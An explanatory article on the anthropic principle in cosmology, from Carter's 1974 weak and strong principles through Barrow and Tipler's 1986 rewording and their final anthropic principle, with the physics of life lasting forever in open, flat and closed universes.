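# The strong anthropic principle and Barrow and Tipler's final anthropic principle

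## Carter's weak and strong principles, 1937 to 1974

Anthropic principles are claims in cosmology about what the existence of observers implies for the universe they observe. The physicist Brandon Carter coined the term in September 1973, at a symposium in Kraków for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. He proposed a weak principle about our place and time within the universe, and a strong principle about the universe as a whole, including its constants of nature. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler reworded the strong principle in their book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* and added the final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out.

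Carter started from the idea of a selection effect, a bias in what anyone can observe that comes from the conditions observers need to exist. Astronomers will always find themselves somewhere that astronomers can live, however rare such places are, so their surroundings are a poor sample of the universe. In *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (2004), Carter included extraterrestrials of comparable intellect among the observers and doubted whether "anthropic" had been the right word.

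### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's reply

A fundamental constant is a quantity that physicists can measure but cannot yet derive from anything deeper, such as the speed of light, the strength of gravity or the charge of the electron. Most of these constants have units, so their numerical values depend on the choice of units, such as metres or miles. Some combinations of constants have no units, and physicists call these dimensionless constants. For example, the proton is about 1,830 times as heavy as the electron, whatever units are used.

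In *The Cosmological Constants*, the physicist Paul Dirac (1937) pointed out that the electric attraction between an electron and a proton is about 10³⁹ times their gravitational attraction. Astronomers at the time estimated that the universe was two billion years old. Dirac expressed that age in an atomic unit, roughly the time light takes to cross an electron in the classical model, and again got about 10³⁹. The mass of the universe divided by the mass of a proton came to about 10⁷⁸, the square of that number.

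Dirac proposed that these numbers are large because the universe is old. If the ratio of the forces stays equal to the age of the universe, t, then gravity has to weaken in proportion to 1/t. The number of protons and neutrons in the universe has to grow as t². Dirac had no evidence for such an increase, but thought the physics of the day was too imprecise to rule it out.

Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, objected that the step from "equal now" to "equal always" wrongly treats the present as a moment like any other. Stefano Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, quotes a 1958 lecture in which Dicke put rough bounds on what he called the epoch of man. Stars must first make the elements heavier than helium and scatter them through space, which takes about a billion years, and the longest-lived stars burn out after roughly 10¹⁴ years. Dicke put the argument in mathematical form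 in a 1961 letter to *Nature*, where he remarked that "carbon is required to make physicists". The lifetime of a star depends on the strength of gravity and, in dimensionless form, is close to Dirac's large number. Anyone able to measure the age of the universe will therefore find an age of about that size, even if gravity stays constant.

Dirac replied in the same issue. He conceded that nothing decisive favored either assumption, but said he preferred the one that "allows the possibility of endless life", because on Dicke's view habitable planets exist only for a limited time (Helge Kragh, *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, 2010).

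Measurements have since ruled out Dirac's 1/t law, under which gravity would now be weakening by about seven parts in a hundred billion each year. The review *Fundamental constants* (2024) explains that weaker gravity would let the Moon drift into a wider and slower orbit. Observatories have been timing laser pulses off reflectors on the lunar surface for more than half a century. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) gives the resulting yearly fractional change in gravity's strength as (−5.0 ± 9.6)×10⁻¹⁵, which is consistent with zero and has an uncertainty several thousand times smaller than the change Dirac's law predicts. This does not by itself prove Dicke right, but his account needs only the ordinary physics of stars.

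### The weak principle

Carter had met Dirac's argument in Hermann Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*, which listed three large-number coincidences that theorists had used to justify exotic theories. The published version of the Kraków talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), argues instead that conventional physics could have predicted all three in advance, though two of the predictions need a premise about observers. Carter presented this as a reaction against exaggerated Copernicanism. Copernicus taught that we must not assume we are at the centre of things, and later cosmologists had extended this into a dogma that our situation is not privileged in any way.

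He worked in Planck units, in which the speed of light, Newton's gravitational constant and the reduced Planck constant all equal one. The unit of time is then about 5×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds and the unit of mass about 2×10⁻⁸ kilograms. The proton's mass, m, is about 8×10⁻²⁰ in these units, and m² measures how weak gravity is.

Bondi's first coincidence can be explained without appealing to observers. Stars differ greatly in size and colour, yet their masses all lie within one or two powers of ten of m⁻², which is a little under twice the mass of the Sun. The physicist Pascual Jordan had thought this called for a revolution in cosmology. Carter explained it with the standard theory of star formation, in which a collapsing gas cloud keeps breaking up until the pieces have a mass of about m⁻², small enough for ordinary gas pressure to help hold them up.

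The second coincidence closely resembles Dirac's. The expansion rate of the universe, H, is roughly m³, and since 1/H is roughly the age of the universe, the age is roughly m⁻³. Carter followed Dicke in using the weak principle to predict this. He wrote that "we must be prepared to take account of the fact that our location ...". Location here includes location in time.

Carter considered a star of mass m⁻², somewhat heavier than the Sun, and estimated its luminosity from how fast light escapes through its gas. To get the star's lifetime, he divided the energy from burning its hydrogen, about a hundredth of its total mass-energy, by that luminosity. The electron's charge and mass contribute a factor of about 180, which the factor of a hundredth nearly cancels, so the lifetime is roughly m⁻³, or 2×10⁵⁷ Planck times. The present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, is about 8×10⁶⁰ Planck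 times.

The two figures differ by a factor of about 4,000, and Carter claimed agreement only "within a few powers of ten". m⁻³ is about four million years, which suits the massive, short-lived stars that made the heavy elements. The Sun will burn hydrogen for roughly ten billion years, which is much closer to the cosmic age, but Carter (2007) notes in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* that small, slow-burning stars follow a more complicated formula. The match is too loose to date the universe, but it is close enough for the puzzle of why two numbers that might have differed by dozens of powers of ten are anywhere near each other.

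Observers like us could not have existed before stars had made carbon. A few observers could still exist long afterwards around the last dim stars, so Carter claims only that observers are rarer at late times.

### The strong principle

Bondi's third coincidence is that the observed density of matter lies near the critical density, which in the models of the time divided universes that collapse again from those that expand for ever. To explain this, Carter needed a premise about more than our location, because the curvature of space is a property of the whole universe and is the same for every observer in it. He therefore proposed the strong principle, that "the Universe (and hence the fundamental parameters on which it depends) must be ...". He also adapted Descartes to express it as *cogito ergo mundus talis est*, "I think, therefore the world is such as it is".

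The derivation uses the Friedmann equation, which relates the expansion rate H to the density ρ and the curvature of space K. In Planck units, this is H² = 8πρ/3 − K. If K is zero, space is flat and the density is exactly critical. As space expands, matter thins out faster than curvature fades, so even a small K eventually becomes important.

If K is positive, space has a finite volume, and the curvature term eventually cancels the density term. Expansion then stops and the universe collapses, which happens sooner the greater the curvature. Observers cannot appear until stars have formed and burned out, so the universe has to last longer than m⁻³, and this limits how large a positive curvature can be.

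If K is instead negative, the expansion has more energy than gravity can overcome. If curvature dominates too early, gravity can never stop the expansion of the slightly denser patches of gas that would otherwise have condensed into galaxies. These patches can start to grow only once the early universe has cooled enough for matter to decouple from radiation, so negative curvature must still be small compared with the density at that time for galaxies to form. Without galaxies, there would presumably be no stars and no observers.

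These limits bound K from above and below, keeping the density near its critical value. Because curvature grows relative to density over time, a negative curvature that was harmless when galaxies began to form might dominate by now. Carter used the observed ratio of matter to radiation to rule this out, so the result does not follow from the existence of observers alone.

The balance looks far more delicate at earlier times. At the same symposium, Stephen Hawking calculated in *The Anisotropy of the Universe at Large Times* that if the expansion rate had been lower by one part in 10¹² when the temperature was ten billion degrees, the universe would have begun to collapse at 1/3000 of its present size, with the temperature still at 10,000 degrees.

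### Prediction, explanation and the world ensemble

Carter held that a weak prediction can be a complete physical explanation but that a strong one, however rigorous, cannot. The difference is whether there is a real range of cases to select from. The universe passes through every age, and observers exist during some of them. Once the physics of stars has determined which ages those are, Dirac's coincidence needs no further explanation. Curvature is different because our universe has only one history of it. If another value would have ruled out observers, we can infer something about the true value from our own existence, but we still do not know how the universe came to have it. A deeper theory might explain that, and Carter mentioned one candidate, a framework based on Ernst Mach's ideas about inertia that would require space to be flat.

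Within a decade physicists had a different explanation: inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the first instant that flattens space almost regardless of its initial curvature. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), an analysis of the microwave background from the South Pole Telescope, notes that inflation should leave curvature well below what instruments can now detect. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which combines a galaxy survey with microwave data, puts the contribution of curvature to the expansion at 0.0021 ± 0.0011, where zero is flat. Some combinations of data in the South Pole analysis lie as much as three standard deviations from zero, so a slight curvature remains possible. Carter's argument, though, only requires the figure to stay below about one for observers to exist, so it doesn't explain why space is hundreds of times flatter than that.

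When no deeper theory can be found, Carter offered "as a last resort" a way to promote a strong prediction to an explanation. It assumes a world ensemble (physicists now usually call it a multiverse), which is a set of universes with all conceivable combinations of initial conditions and fundamental constants. Observers can exist in only some of these universes, the "cognizable subset". If all the universes in that subset share a feature, every observer will find it. The existence of observers then limits the constants of nature they can find, as it limited the age of the universe in Dicke's argument. If only most of the universes share the feature, the explanation also needs a probability measure, a rule for how much weight to give each kind of universe. In an unpublished text of 1970, which Bettini quotes, Carter called the choice of measure "a deep problem".

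His example was the weakness of gravity. Stars carry heat outward by radiation or by convection, the churning of hot gas. Among ordinary hydrogen-burning stars, blue giants mainly radiate and red dwarfs mainly convect. Carter had found in a 1967 preprint, which he posted in 2007 as *The significance of numerical coincidences in nature*, that both kinds exist only because of a numerical accident. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electric force, is about 1/137, and its ninth power, 6×10⁻²⁰, happens to be close to m. These stars would all be red and convective if gravity were significantly weaker, and all blue and radiative if it were rather stronger.

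Carter then guessed that planets form only around stars that go through a strongly convective phase when young, a step he called "highly speculative". Large stars leave that phase early and keep much more of their spin, which may mean that they never lost any to planets. If the guess is right, stronger gravity would mean no planets and presumably no observers. This sets an upper limit on the strength of gravity but does not explain why it should be close to that limit. To explain that, Carter had to assume that the measure on the ensemble favours constants close to one, so that gravity in a typical inhabited universe is about as strong as it can be while still allowing planets to form. By 2007 he was exploring another idea, that gravity has to be weak for planets and brains to contain enough matter.

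Carter would have preferred to see the constants derived from deeper mathematics. But many universes did not seem very extravagant to him compared with Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe has many equally real branches. If physicists kept finding strict anthropic limits on the constants while every attempt to derive the constants failed, he thought that would be evidence for an ensemble of universes, "even if one did not like it".

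Two of Carter's Cambridge colleagues, Barry Collins and Hawking, had already published an argument that used an ensemble of universes. In *Why is the universe isotropic?* (1973), they asked why the universe looks so nearly the same in every direction. They showed that, among models with the same conditions at every point of space, only a vanishingly small fraction become isotropic. One possible explanation was that there are infinitely many universes, with all possible initial conditions. Only those expanding just fast enough to escape collapse would form galaxies, and these generally become isotropic as well, so Collins and Hawking answered their question with "because we are here".

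Without the ensemble, that sentence seems to make people alive today the cause of how the universe has expanded for billions of years. George Ellis (2018), in his *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, traces some of the suspicion of anthropic reasoning to this apparent reversal of cause and effect. In Kraków, Hawking still allowed that isotropy is "in a sense" a consequence of our existence, but he explained that an expansion rate close to critical both makes the universe isotropic and lets galaxies, and therefore people, form. Our existence is then good evidence of isotropy, but to explain isotropy, Collins and Hawking needed the other universes to be real, nearly all of them anisotropic and uninhabited.

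## How Barrow and Tipler reworded the strong principle, and the dispute over "must"

In their 1986 book, Barrow and Tipler complained that few people had tried to state the anthropic principle precisely, and they offered their own definitions. They kept Carter's labels but changed what each one covers.

| | Carter, 1974 | Barrow and Tipler, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak principle | Our location in space and time must be compatible with our existence as observers. | The need for sites where carbon-based life can evolve, and for enough time for it to have done so, restricts the values we observe for "all physical and cosmological quantities" (page 16). |
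| Strong principle | The universe, "and hence the fundamental parameters on which it depends", must admit observers at some stage. | The properties of the universe must be ones "which allow life to develop within it" at some point in its history (page 21). |

Carter's weak principle concerns only where and when we live, while Barrow and Tipler's also covers the constants of nature. On page 19 they apply their version to a set of universes with different properties, only some of which could contain observers like us. Carter had put that argument under his strong principle. Their weak principle also refers to carbon-based life rather than observers, and they accept that it might not restrict what other forms of life would observe.

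As a result, physicists can give the same argument opposite labels. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, used selection among many universes to explain the cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space, and called this "a weak form of the anthropic principle". Carter later listed the same explanation as an application of the strong principle. The difference between the two weak versions is easy to overlook. Ćirković, in *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past*, quotes them as alternative definitions of one principle.

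Barrow and Tipler left Carter's "hence" out of their version of the strong principle. Carter had used the word to deduce the values a universe's constants must have from the kind of universe observers need. He offered the principle as a means of prediction and turned to the world ensemble for explanation. Barrow and Tipler present the principle on page 21 as a way to give a "reason" for large numbers like Dirac's, though they warn on page 23 that it is "quite speculative".

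### Three readings of the strong principle

On page 22, Barrow and Tipler offer three interpretations of the strong principle. The most obvious is that someone designed the universe to produce and sustain observers. They regard this as a religious view that nobody can prove or disprove. They name the chemist Lawrence Henderson and the astronomer Fred Hoyle as scientists who took it seriously.

Another is the participatory principle, that "observers are necessary to bring the Universe into being". It comes from the physicist John Wheeler's suggestion about quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a combination of several possible states until a measurement finds it in one of them. *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (Hallberg, 1988) explains how Wheeler extended this to the whole universe. For Wheeler, an observation is an irreversible effect on an everyday-sized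 object that a person could check, and without observations physical processes remain indefinite. If being real means being definite, only a universe that produces observers at some time can be fully real.

Hallberg objects that observers had to evolve, and that evolution needed particular molecules to react in particular ways long before anyone could observe them. Wheeler would need an account of partly real molecules, which nobody has worked out. Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, adds that even if conscious observers trigger the change from many possible states to one, the world is no more real after the change than before it. Wheeler himself called the idea "too frail a reed to stand either advocacy or criticism".

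The remaining interpretation is that our universe could not exist without an ensemble of other universes. Barrow and Tipler connect this with Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics and think it may have testable consequences. Carter had assumed other universes to explain the constants, which is a weaker claim than saying that ours could not exist without them.

### The two senses of "must"

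Suppose Anna has won a raffle. She must have bought a ticket, because nobody can win without one. But it does not follow that she was bound to buy a ticket. She could have walked past the stall and not won.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the strong principle. "Necessarily, if there are observers, the universe permits them" is trivially true. Since we exist, it follows that the universe permits observers, but not that it had to. If O stands for "there are observers", P for "the universe permits observers" and □ for "necessarily", then □(O → P) and O give P. To reach □P by this route, we would need □O, the premise that observers were bound to exist.

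The design and participatory readings are both attempts to fill this gap. A sufficiently powerful designer who wanted observers would ensure that they existed, and if a universe without observers cannot be real, every real universe has observers. But these are large claims about the world, and our existence alone does not establish either of them.

Commentators disagree about whether the 1986 wording changed the meaning of Carter's principle. Ellis considers the two versions "essentially the same". Lewis and Barnes (2021), in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, think Carter used "must" as in "there is frost on the ground, so it must be cold outside", and that Barrow and Tipler gave the word "full speculative licence". Earman distinguishes a selection principle, about what observers can expect to find, from a "reality principle", which holds that a universe can be actual only if it at least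 makes observers possible. He thinks Barrow and Tipler's wording suggests the reality principle.

Ellis is right that the sentences are similar, and Carter's was also open to misreading. The philosopher George Gale in 1981 and Hallberg in 1988 both took Carter to mean that a universe without observers could not be real. The clearest difference is that Carter went on to derive limits on the curvature of space from our existence, whereas Barrow and Tipler went on to ask why a universe might have to contain life.

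Carter tried to correct the misreading. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), he wrote that "our mere existence as intelligent observers imposes restrictions" on the general properties of the universe as well as on our situation. "Imposes" could still suggest that we cause those properties, but Ellis reads the sentence as a deduction from our existence. Earman reports that Carter explicitly rejected the reality principle in the same paper.

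In 2004, Carter complained that people had used his term to mean that the universe was made for our kind of life. He called this idea a "finality principle", meaning a claim about purpose, and said it contradicted what he had intended. (It is different from Barrow and Tipler's final principle.) He now distinguished his weak and strong principles by how they assign the prior probability of our situation. The weak principle spreads it over all comparable observers in one model of the universe, while the strong principle spreads it over observers in an ensemble of models with different constants. The strong principle would be unnecessary if physicists could derive all the constants from a fundamental theory.

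### Leslie's argument for design or many universes

If "must" only marks a deduction, the strong principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't explain why the universe permits observers. Many small changes to the physical constants would apparently prevent stars or chemistry. The philosopher John Leslie argued that this is evidence for either a designer or many universes, and Earman set out to answer him.

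Earman agreed that our existence alone does not remove the puzzle. In his example, Harry's car plunges over a cliff, and Harry wakes up without a broken bone. He should not be surprised that he fails to observe his mangled body, since he could not observe anything if he were dead, but he can still reasonably wonder how he survived.

But Earman denied that being puzzled is a reason to believe in other universes, since a deeper theory might fix the constants, or they might not need explaining. He imagined a species of mud worms marvelling that they could not live if mud conducted heat slightly differently. Lewis and Barnes respond to a similar joke by the novelist Douglas Adams, about a puddle that thinks its hole was made to fit it. They reply that a puddle can fit any hole, but life could not exist in every universe, because in some of the alternatives no two particles would ever stick together.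 Their reply also applies to Earman's example, because nothing could live in a universe without any structures, even if other creatures could live in different mud.

Earman's more serious objection concerns what it means to call a habitable universe improbable. He pictured a creator throwing a dart at a board on which every point stands for a possible universe. If the creator makes only the universe that the dart hits, and habitable universes cover a tiny part of the board, our universe was a lucky throw. The fact that nobody would have seen a miss does not make it less lucky. But if enough different universes exist, some will very probably be habitable, and observers will find themselves in those.

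The explanation therefore needs evidence for other universes that is independent of the puzzle. In 1987 Earman saw a promising source in the physicist Andrei Linde's version of inflation, in which distant regions of a much larger universe can have different particle physics. String theory, a candidate for a fundamental theory of all the forces, later strengthened the case. Weinberg's *Living in the Multiverse* (2005) cites an estimate that string theory allows between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of universe with positive vacuum energy. Ellis cautions that inflation can produce many regions without giving them different constants, so the combined picture still depends on extra assumptions.

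### Hoyle's resonance

Ellis identifies two cases in which anthropic reasoning may have predicted something that nobody yet knew. In one, Hoyle concluded in the early 1950s that stars could make the observed amount of carbon from three helium nuclei only if the carbon nucleus had an excited state, or resonance, at about 7.68 million electronvolts. Experimenters found this resonance soon afterwards.

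Since life as we know it needs carbon, one could have predicted the resonance from our existence. But Ellis notes that Hoyle reasoned at the time from the abundance of carbon, not from the existence of life, and would have reached the same result in a lifeless universe with as much carbon. Weinberg doubts that the resonance shows fine tuning. Some states of the carbon nucleus behave like a cluster of three helium nuclei, and he thinks the ordinary forces between those nuclei could naturally produce a state of this kind.

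### Weinberg's bound on the cosmological constant

The other case is a better test, because it led to a calculation before the decisive measurement. Known quantum fields at well-understood energies should give empty space an energy density about 10⁵⁶ times larger than observations allow. Some other contribution could cancel this, but the cancellation would have to be exact to 56 decimal places, and nobody has found a mechanism for it.

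In 1987 Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be without preventing observers from arising. As space expands, matter thins out but the energy density of empty space stays the same. Once that energy dominates, a positive constant makes the expansion accelerate, and matter that has not already begun to collapse into galaxies never will. Barrow and Tipler had already limited how negative the constant could be, since too negative a value would make the universe collapse before intelligent life could arise.

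Martel and colleagues calculate when a patch of the early universe will collapse if the cosmological constant is positive. Suppose that, when the first atoms formed, the average density of matter was ρ and the patch was denser than average by a fraction δ. The patch will collapse only if the vacuum energy density is less than about 0.69ρδ³. Doubling δ therefore raises this limit eightfold.

Astronomers had seen galaxies from a time when distances in the universe were a fifth of what they are now, so matter was 5³, or 125, times as dense. The limit on the constant is therefore more than a hundred times the present density of matter. Weinberg first suggested that the constant would be near its limit, but observations soon ruled this out.

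Martel and colleagues then asked what a typical observer would find. They multiplied each value's prior probability, its probability before considering observers, by the fraction of matter that would end up in galaxies. They used a flat prior, which makes equal ranges of values equally likely. They chose it because the values compatible with galaxies cover a tiny range by the standards of particle physics, and no known theory makes zero a special point within that range.

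They concluded that anthropic reasoning could not explain the constant if the constant supplied much less than 60% of the critical density. Observations of exploding stars in 1998 then gave about 70%, or 2.3 times the present density of matter. The team had put the chance of a value that small at 12%. Weinberg's updated calculation in 2005 raised this to 15.6%, with a median value of 13.3 times the density of matter. The probability fell to 7.2% if smaller concentrations of matter could also hold on to the heavy elements that early stars produced. The observed value was lower than expected, but chance could easily account for the difference.

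A more recent test gave a less favourable result. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, modelled universes with cosmological constants from zero to 100,000 times the observed value. In our universe, about 23% of ordinary matter eventually becomes stars. The share peaks at 27% when the constant is a tenth of ours, and drops below 5% only when it is more than a hundred times ours.

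Sorini and colleagues assumed that the number of observers is proportional to this share, and kept the flat prior. The median constant is then 539 times the observed one, compared with about six times in Weinberg's 2005 calculation. The chance of a value as small as ours is 0.5%. A flat prior gives the range from 100 to 200 times the observed value a hundred times as much weight as the range from zero to the observed value, and star formation declines too slowly to offset this.

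They conclude that either there is no multiverse, other constants vary too, or some assumption is wrong. A prior that is flat in the vacuum's energy scale, whose fourth power sets the constant, would raise the probability from 0.5% to 39%. But they know of no compelling theoretical reason for that prior, and choosing it because it gives the right answer would defeat the purpose of the test.

The prediction can get worse if other quantities also vary. If the early universe were lumpier (a larger δ), galaxies could form despite a much larger cosmological constant. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* concludes that the constant and the lumpiness are then each about a hundred times smaller than their most likely values. Weinberg mentions a partial reply, that selection still predicts the ratio of the constant to the cube of the lumpiness. The lumpiness itself then still needs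 an explanation.

### The measure problem and the charge of untestability

Ellis lists five criticisms of the anthropic principle, two of them about its name. One is that "anthropic" wrongly suggests that only humans matter, and the other is that "principle" is a grand word for a selection effect or even a tautology. He replies that the usual limits would plausibly apply to any intelligent life made of matter, and that working out what different constants would do to a universe is far from trivial.

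A third criticism is that physicists who appeal to a multiverse have given up on physical explanation. The mathematician Roger Penrose wrote that theorists invoke the principle when they lack "a good enough theory to explain the observed facts". Weinberg answers that some quantities may depend on where we are, as the Earth's distance from the Sun does, so that no fundamental theory could predict them.

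The fourth criticism is that predictions depend on the probability measure. In an infinite multiverse, every kind of universe that can occur may occur infinitely often, which makes it unclear what it means for one kind to be more common than another. For example, every second whole number is even in the usual order, but if we list the same numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only every third number is even.

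De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, acknowledge that a flat prior fits the observed constant reasonably well, but that the prediction depends on the measure because a realistic multiverse grows without limit. Ellis cites the physicists Roberto Trotta and Glenn Starkman, who weighted universes by the number of observations their inhabitants could make and concluded that anthropic reasoning cannot explain the constant unless something more fundamental determines which weighting to use.

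Defenders reply by proposing a measure and working out its consequences. *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* (2015) argues for the causal patch measure, which counts only what lies within one observer's causal reach and so avoids comparing infinite volumes. This makes the calculation possible, but defenders still need a reason to accept the measure other than the observed value of the constant.

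Ellis's last criticism is that we cannot observe other universes. *Anthropic predictions* replies that anthropic models make statistical predictions, which observations can contradict at a stated level of confidence. The 0.5% result, for example, counts heavily against one simple ensemble. Schellekens (2008), in *The Emperor's Last Clothes*, adds that ordinary physics and mathematics can settle whether string theory allows many sets of laws. But a theory that allows other universes does not show that they exist. Ellis accepts that Weinberg's result makes a multiverse more plausible, but argues that no value of the constant could prove or disprove one.

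In *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, Huang (2026) proposes a model with more specific consequences. A negative cosmological constant and the energy of a very light field can together accelerate the expansion for a time, but every universe in the model eventually collapses. Each universe therefore gives observers a limited period, typically a few tens of billions of years, and Huang weights the universes by the length of that period. The chance that matter makes up between 10% and 90% of the energy an observer finds is then about 40%, so our figure of roughly 30% is unsurprising.

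Huang does not claim that this weighting is better than the alternatives. But the model predicts that the energy driving the acceleration changes over time. Current data favour such a change over a constant at 2.7 standard deviations, short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. More precise measurements of the expansion could rule the model out, although another kind of multiverse might still exist.

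## The final anthropic principle of 1986 and the physics it needs

Barrow and Tipler state on page 23 of their book the final principle that "intelligent information-processing must come into existence in the Universe" and that, once it exists, "it will never die out". This goes further than their strong principle, which requires the universe to allow life but does not require life to become intelligent or last.

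They give one reason for it. Suppose that intelligent life had to arise. If it died out at our stage of development, long before it had any measurable effect on the universe at large, "it is hard to see why it must have come into existence". (They leave aside any effect that observers have through quantum mechanics, as in Wheeler's participatory principle.)

This explains why they found the idea worth exploring, but the final principle does not follow from it. An unavoidable event need not serve any later purpose; the Sun's burning out is an example. Even if life had to change the universe on a large scale, it could still die out afterwards. Barrow and Tipler's warning that the strong principle is "quite speculative" covers the final principle too. In their last chapter, they ask what the universe and its particles would have to be like for life to last for ever.

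### Dyson's study of an ever-expanding universe

Nineteenth-century physicists expected the universe to end in a heat death, with energy spread so evenly that nothing could use it. In 1977 Weinberg foresaw only endless cold or intolerable heat, and wrote that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless". In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson replied that nobody could calculate the far future without including what life might do, and worked out how life could survive in a universe that expands and cools forever.

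Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its material, so life could move into new materials as the old ones failed. He also assumed that the speed of thought and the energy used per thought are both proportional to temperature. At half the temperature, a suitably redesigned creature would think half as fast and use half as much energy per thought. It would need a quarter of the power, and a fixed store of energy would allow more thoughts.

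This plan would fail below a certain temperature, because life could not get rid of its waste heat. The heat that life produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most a radiator can emit falls with the cube. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate for a growing share of its time while its radiator ran continuously.

In his example, the temperature and the share of time awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of experience is proportional to their product, t^(−3/4), so total experience grows without limit as t^(1/4). The average power is proportional to the share of time awake multiplied by the square of the temperature, so it falls as t^(−9/8), which is fast enough to keep the total energy finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about 6×10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

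Dyson saw no such escape in a closed universe, because it eventually collapses. To fit endless experience into the time available, life would have to run hotter than the rising background radiation and use infinite energy. He admitted that the thought of it gave him "a feeling of claustrophobia", but Barrow and Tipler came to prefer a closed universe.

### Life as a program

Barrow and Tipler agree with Dyson that the material does not matter. On page 659 they describe a human being as "a program designed to run on particular hardware called a human body", and compare the program to the soul as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood it. They accept that our species will become extinct, because human bodies cannot survive the conditions of the far future. A program could continue on other hardware, so they expect intelligent machines to carry on our civilization and its values. In a reply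 to a critic in The New York Review of Books, Tipler wrote that thinking of such machines as people is "essential in understanding FAP", the book's abbreviation for the final principle.

Machines could also spread life through space. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a machine could, in theory, build any device, including a copy of itself. Barrow and Tipler imagine such a probe with human-level intelligence. It would travel to a nearby star, build copies of itself from asteroids and comets, and send them on to the next stars. They estimate that these probes could cover the Galaxy in less than 300 million years even with the chemical rockets of the 1980s, travelling at about 90 kilometres per second. They take the absence of alien probes from the Solar System as evidence that we are alone in the Galaxy, which would leave our descendants to spread life through it.

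### What "never die out" means

On page 659 Barrow and Tipler set three conditions for life to continue for ever:

1. Information processing continues to the end of time along at least one path that an observer could follow.
2. The total amount of information processed from now on is infinite, counting only regions that can send signals to that path.
3. The amount of information in storage grows without limit as the end of time approaches.

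Time may end after a finite period as measured by an ordinary clock, but Barrow and Tipler argue that living beings should instead measure time by the number of bits they process. For example, a machine with one hour left could take half an hour to have its first thought, a quarter of an hour for the next, an eighth for the one after that, and so on. It would still have infinitely many thoughts to come, however little of the hour remained.

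This resembles Zeno's paradox, in which a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on, and so apparently never arrives. Barrow and Tipler answer on pages 666 and 667 that the runner's stages only divide up one movement, while each step in an endless computation would be a separate physical event. A machine of this kind therefore needs a physical process that speeds up without limit.

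The storage condition rules out living for ever by repeating the same thoughts. A computer with a finite memory has a finite number of states, so it must eventually run out of new thoughts. Dyson had also called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory". He proposed recording information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory would grow only as the logarithm of time.

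### The energy needed for each bit

A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has an entropy, a measure of disorder, of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting the cell for reuse removes that entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the computer must release at least that much entropy to its surroundings as heat. At temperature T, this takes an energy of at least kT ln 2, so a computer with energy E can process at most E/(kT ln 2) bits.

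At the background radiation's current temperature of about 3 kelvin, processing each bit takes at least 3×10⁻²³ joules. Converting the entire mass of the Earth into energy would give life about 5×10⁴¹ joules, enough for roughly 10⁶⁴ bits. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, put the limit for a planetary system like ours, including its star, at 7×10⁶⁹ bits. Barrow and Tipler's figure for all the matter in the visible universe is 10⁹⁸ bits.

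Critics had argued that a computer could avoid using this energy by never discarding information. Barrow and Tipler reply on page 663 that information still has to enter the machine and move between its parts, which takes energy too. If they are wrong, life needs less energy than they assume.

### How the total can become infinite

All these limits are finite. To process infinitely many bits, life needs either a temperature that falls toward zero or an energy supply that grows without limit. With available power P at temperature T, the processing rate is at most P/(kT ln 2), so life can process infinitely many bits only if this maximum rate adds up to infinity over the whole future.

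For open and closed universes, Barrow and Tipler's main source of power is shear, which means that space expands or contracts at different rates in different directions. Radiation arriving from the direction of fastest expansion is colder than the rest. Life could run engines on this temperature difference, as a steam engine does between its boiler and condenser.

In an open universe, which expands for ever, distances eventually grow in proportion to the age t, and the temperature falls as 1/t. The energy density of the shear falls as t⁻², but the volume that life occupies grows as t³, so the energy available grows as t and the power is constant. Dividing this power by the temperature gives an information-processing rate that grows as t, so the total information processed grows as t².

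A flat universe also expands for ever, but Barrow and Tipler assume that life there has only a fixed supply of electrons and positrons as fuel. The temperature falls as t^(−2/3), so life can process more bits per unit of energy by waiting. If its power use falls as t^(−4/3), it uses a finite amount of energy. The processing rate then falls as t^(−4/3) × t^(2/3), or t^(−2/3), and the total number of bits processed still grows without limit, as t^(1/3).

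In a closed universe, let t be the time left before the end. Shear dominates the last stage of the collapse, and the calculation on pages 666 and 667 then runs as follows:

- The average size of the universe, R, shrinks as t^(1/3), so its volume shrinks as t.
- The energy density of the shear rises as R⁻⁶, which is t⁻².
- Multiplying density by volume gives an available energy that rises as t⁻¹. The power, its rate of change, rises as t⁻².
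- The temperature rises as 1/R, which is t^(−1/3).
- Dividing power by temperature gives a processing rate of t^(−5/3).

Adding up this rate from a fixed starting time gives a total that grows as t^(−2/3), where t is the time remaining. Near the end, the total roughly quadruples each time t falls to an eighth of its value, and this can happen infinitely often before t reaches zero. The rising heat increases the energy needed to process each bit, but the available power grows faster than that energy requirement.

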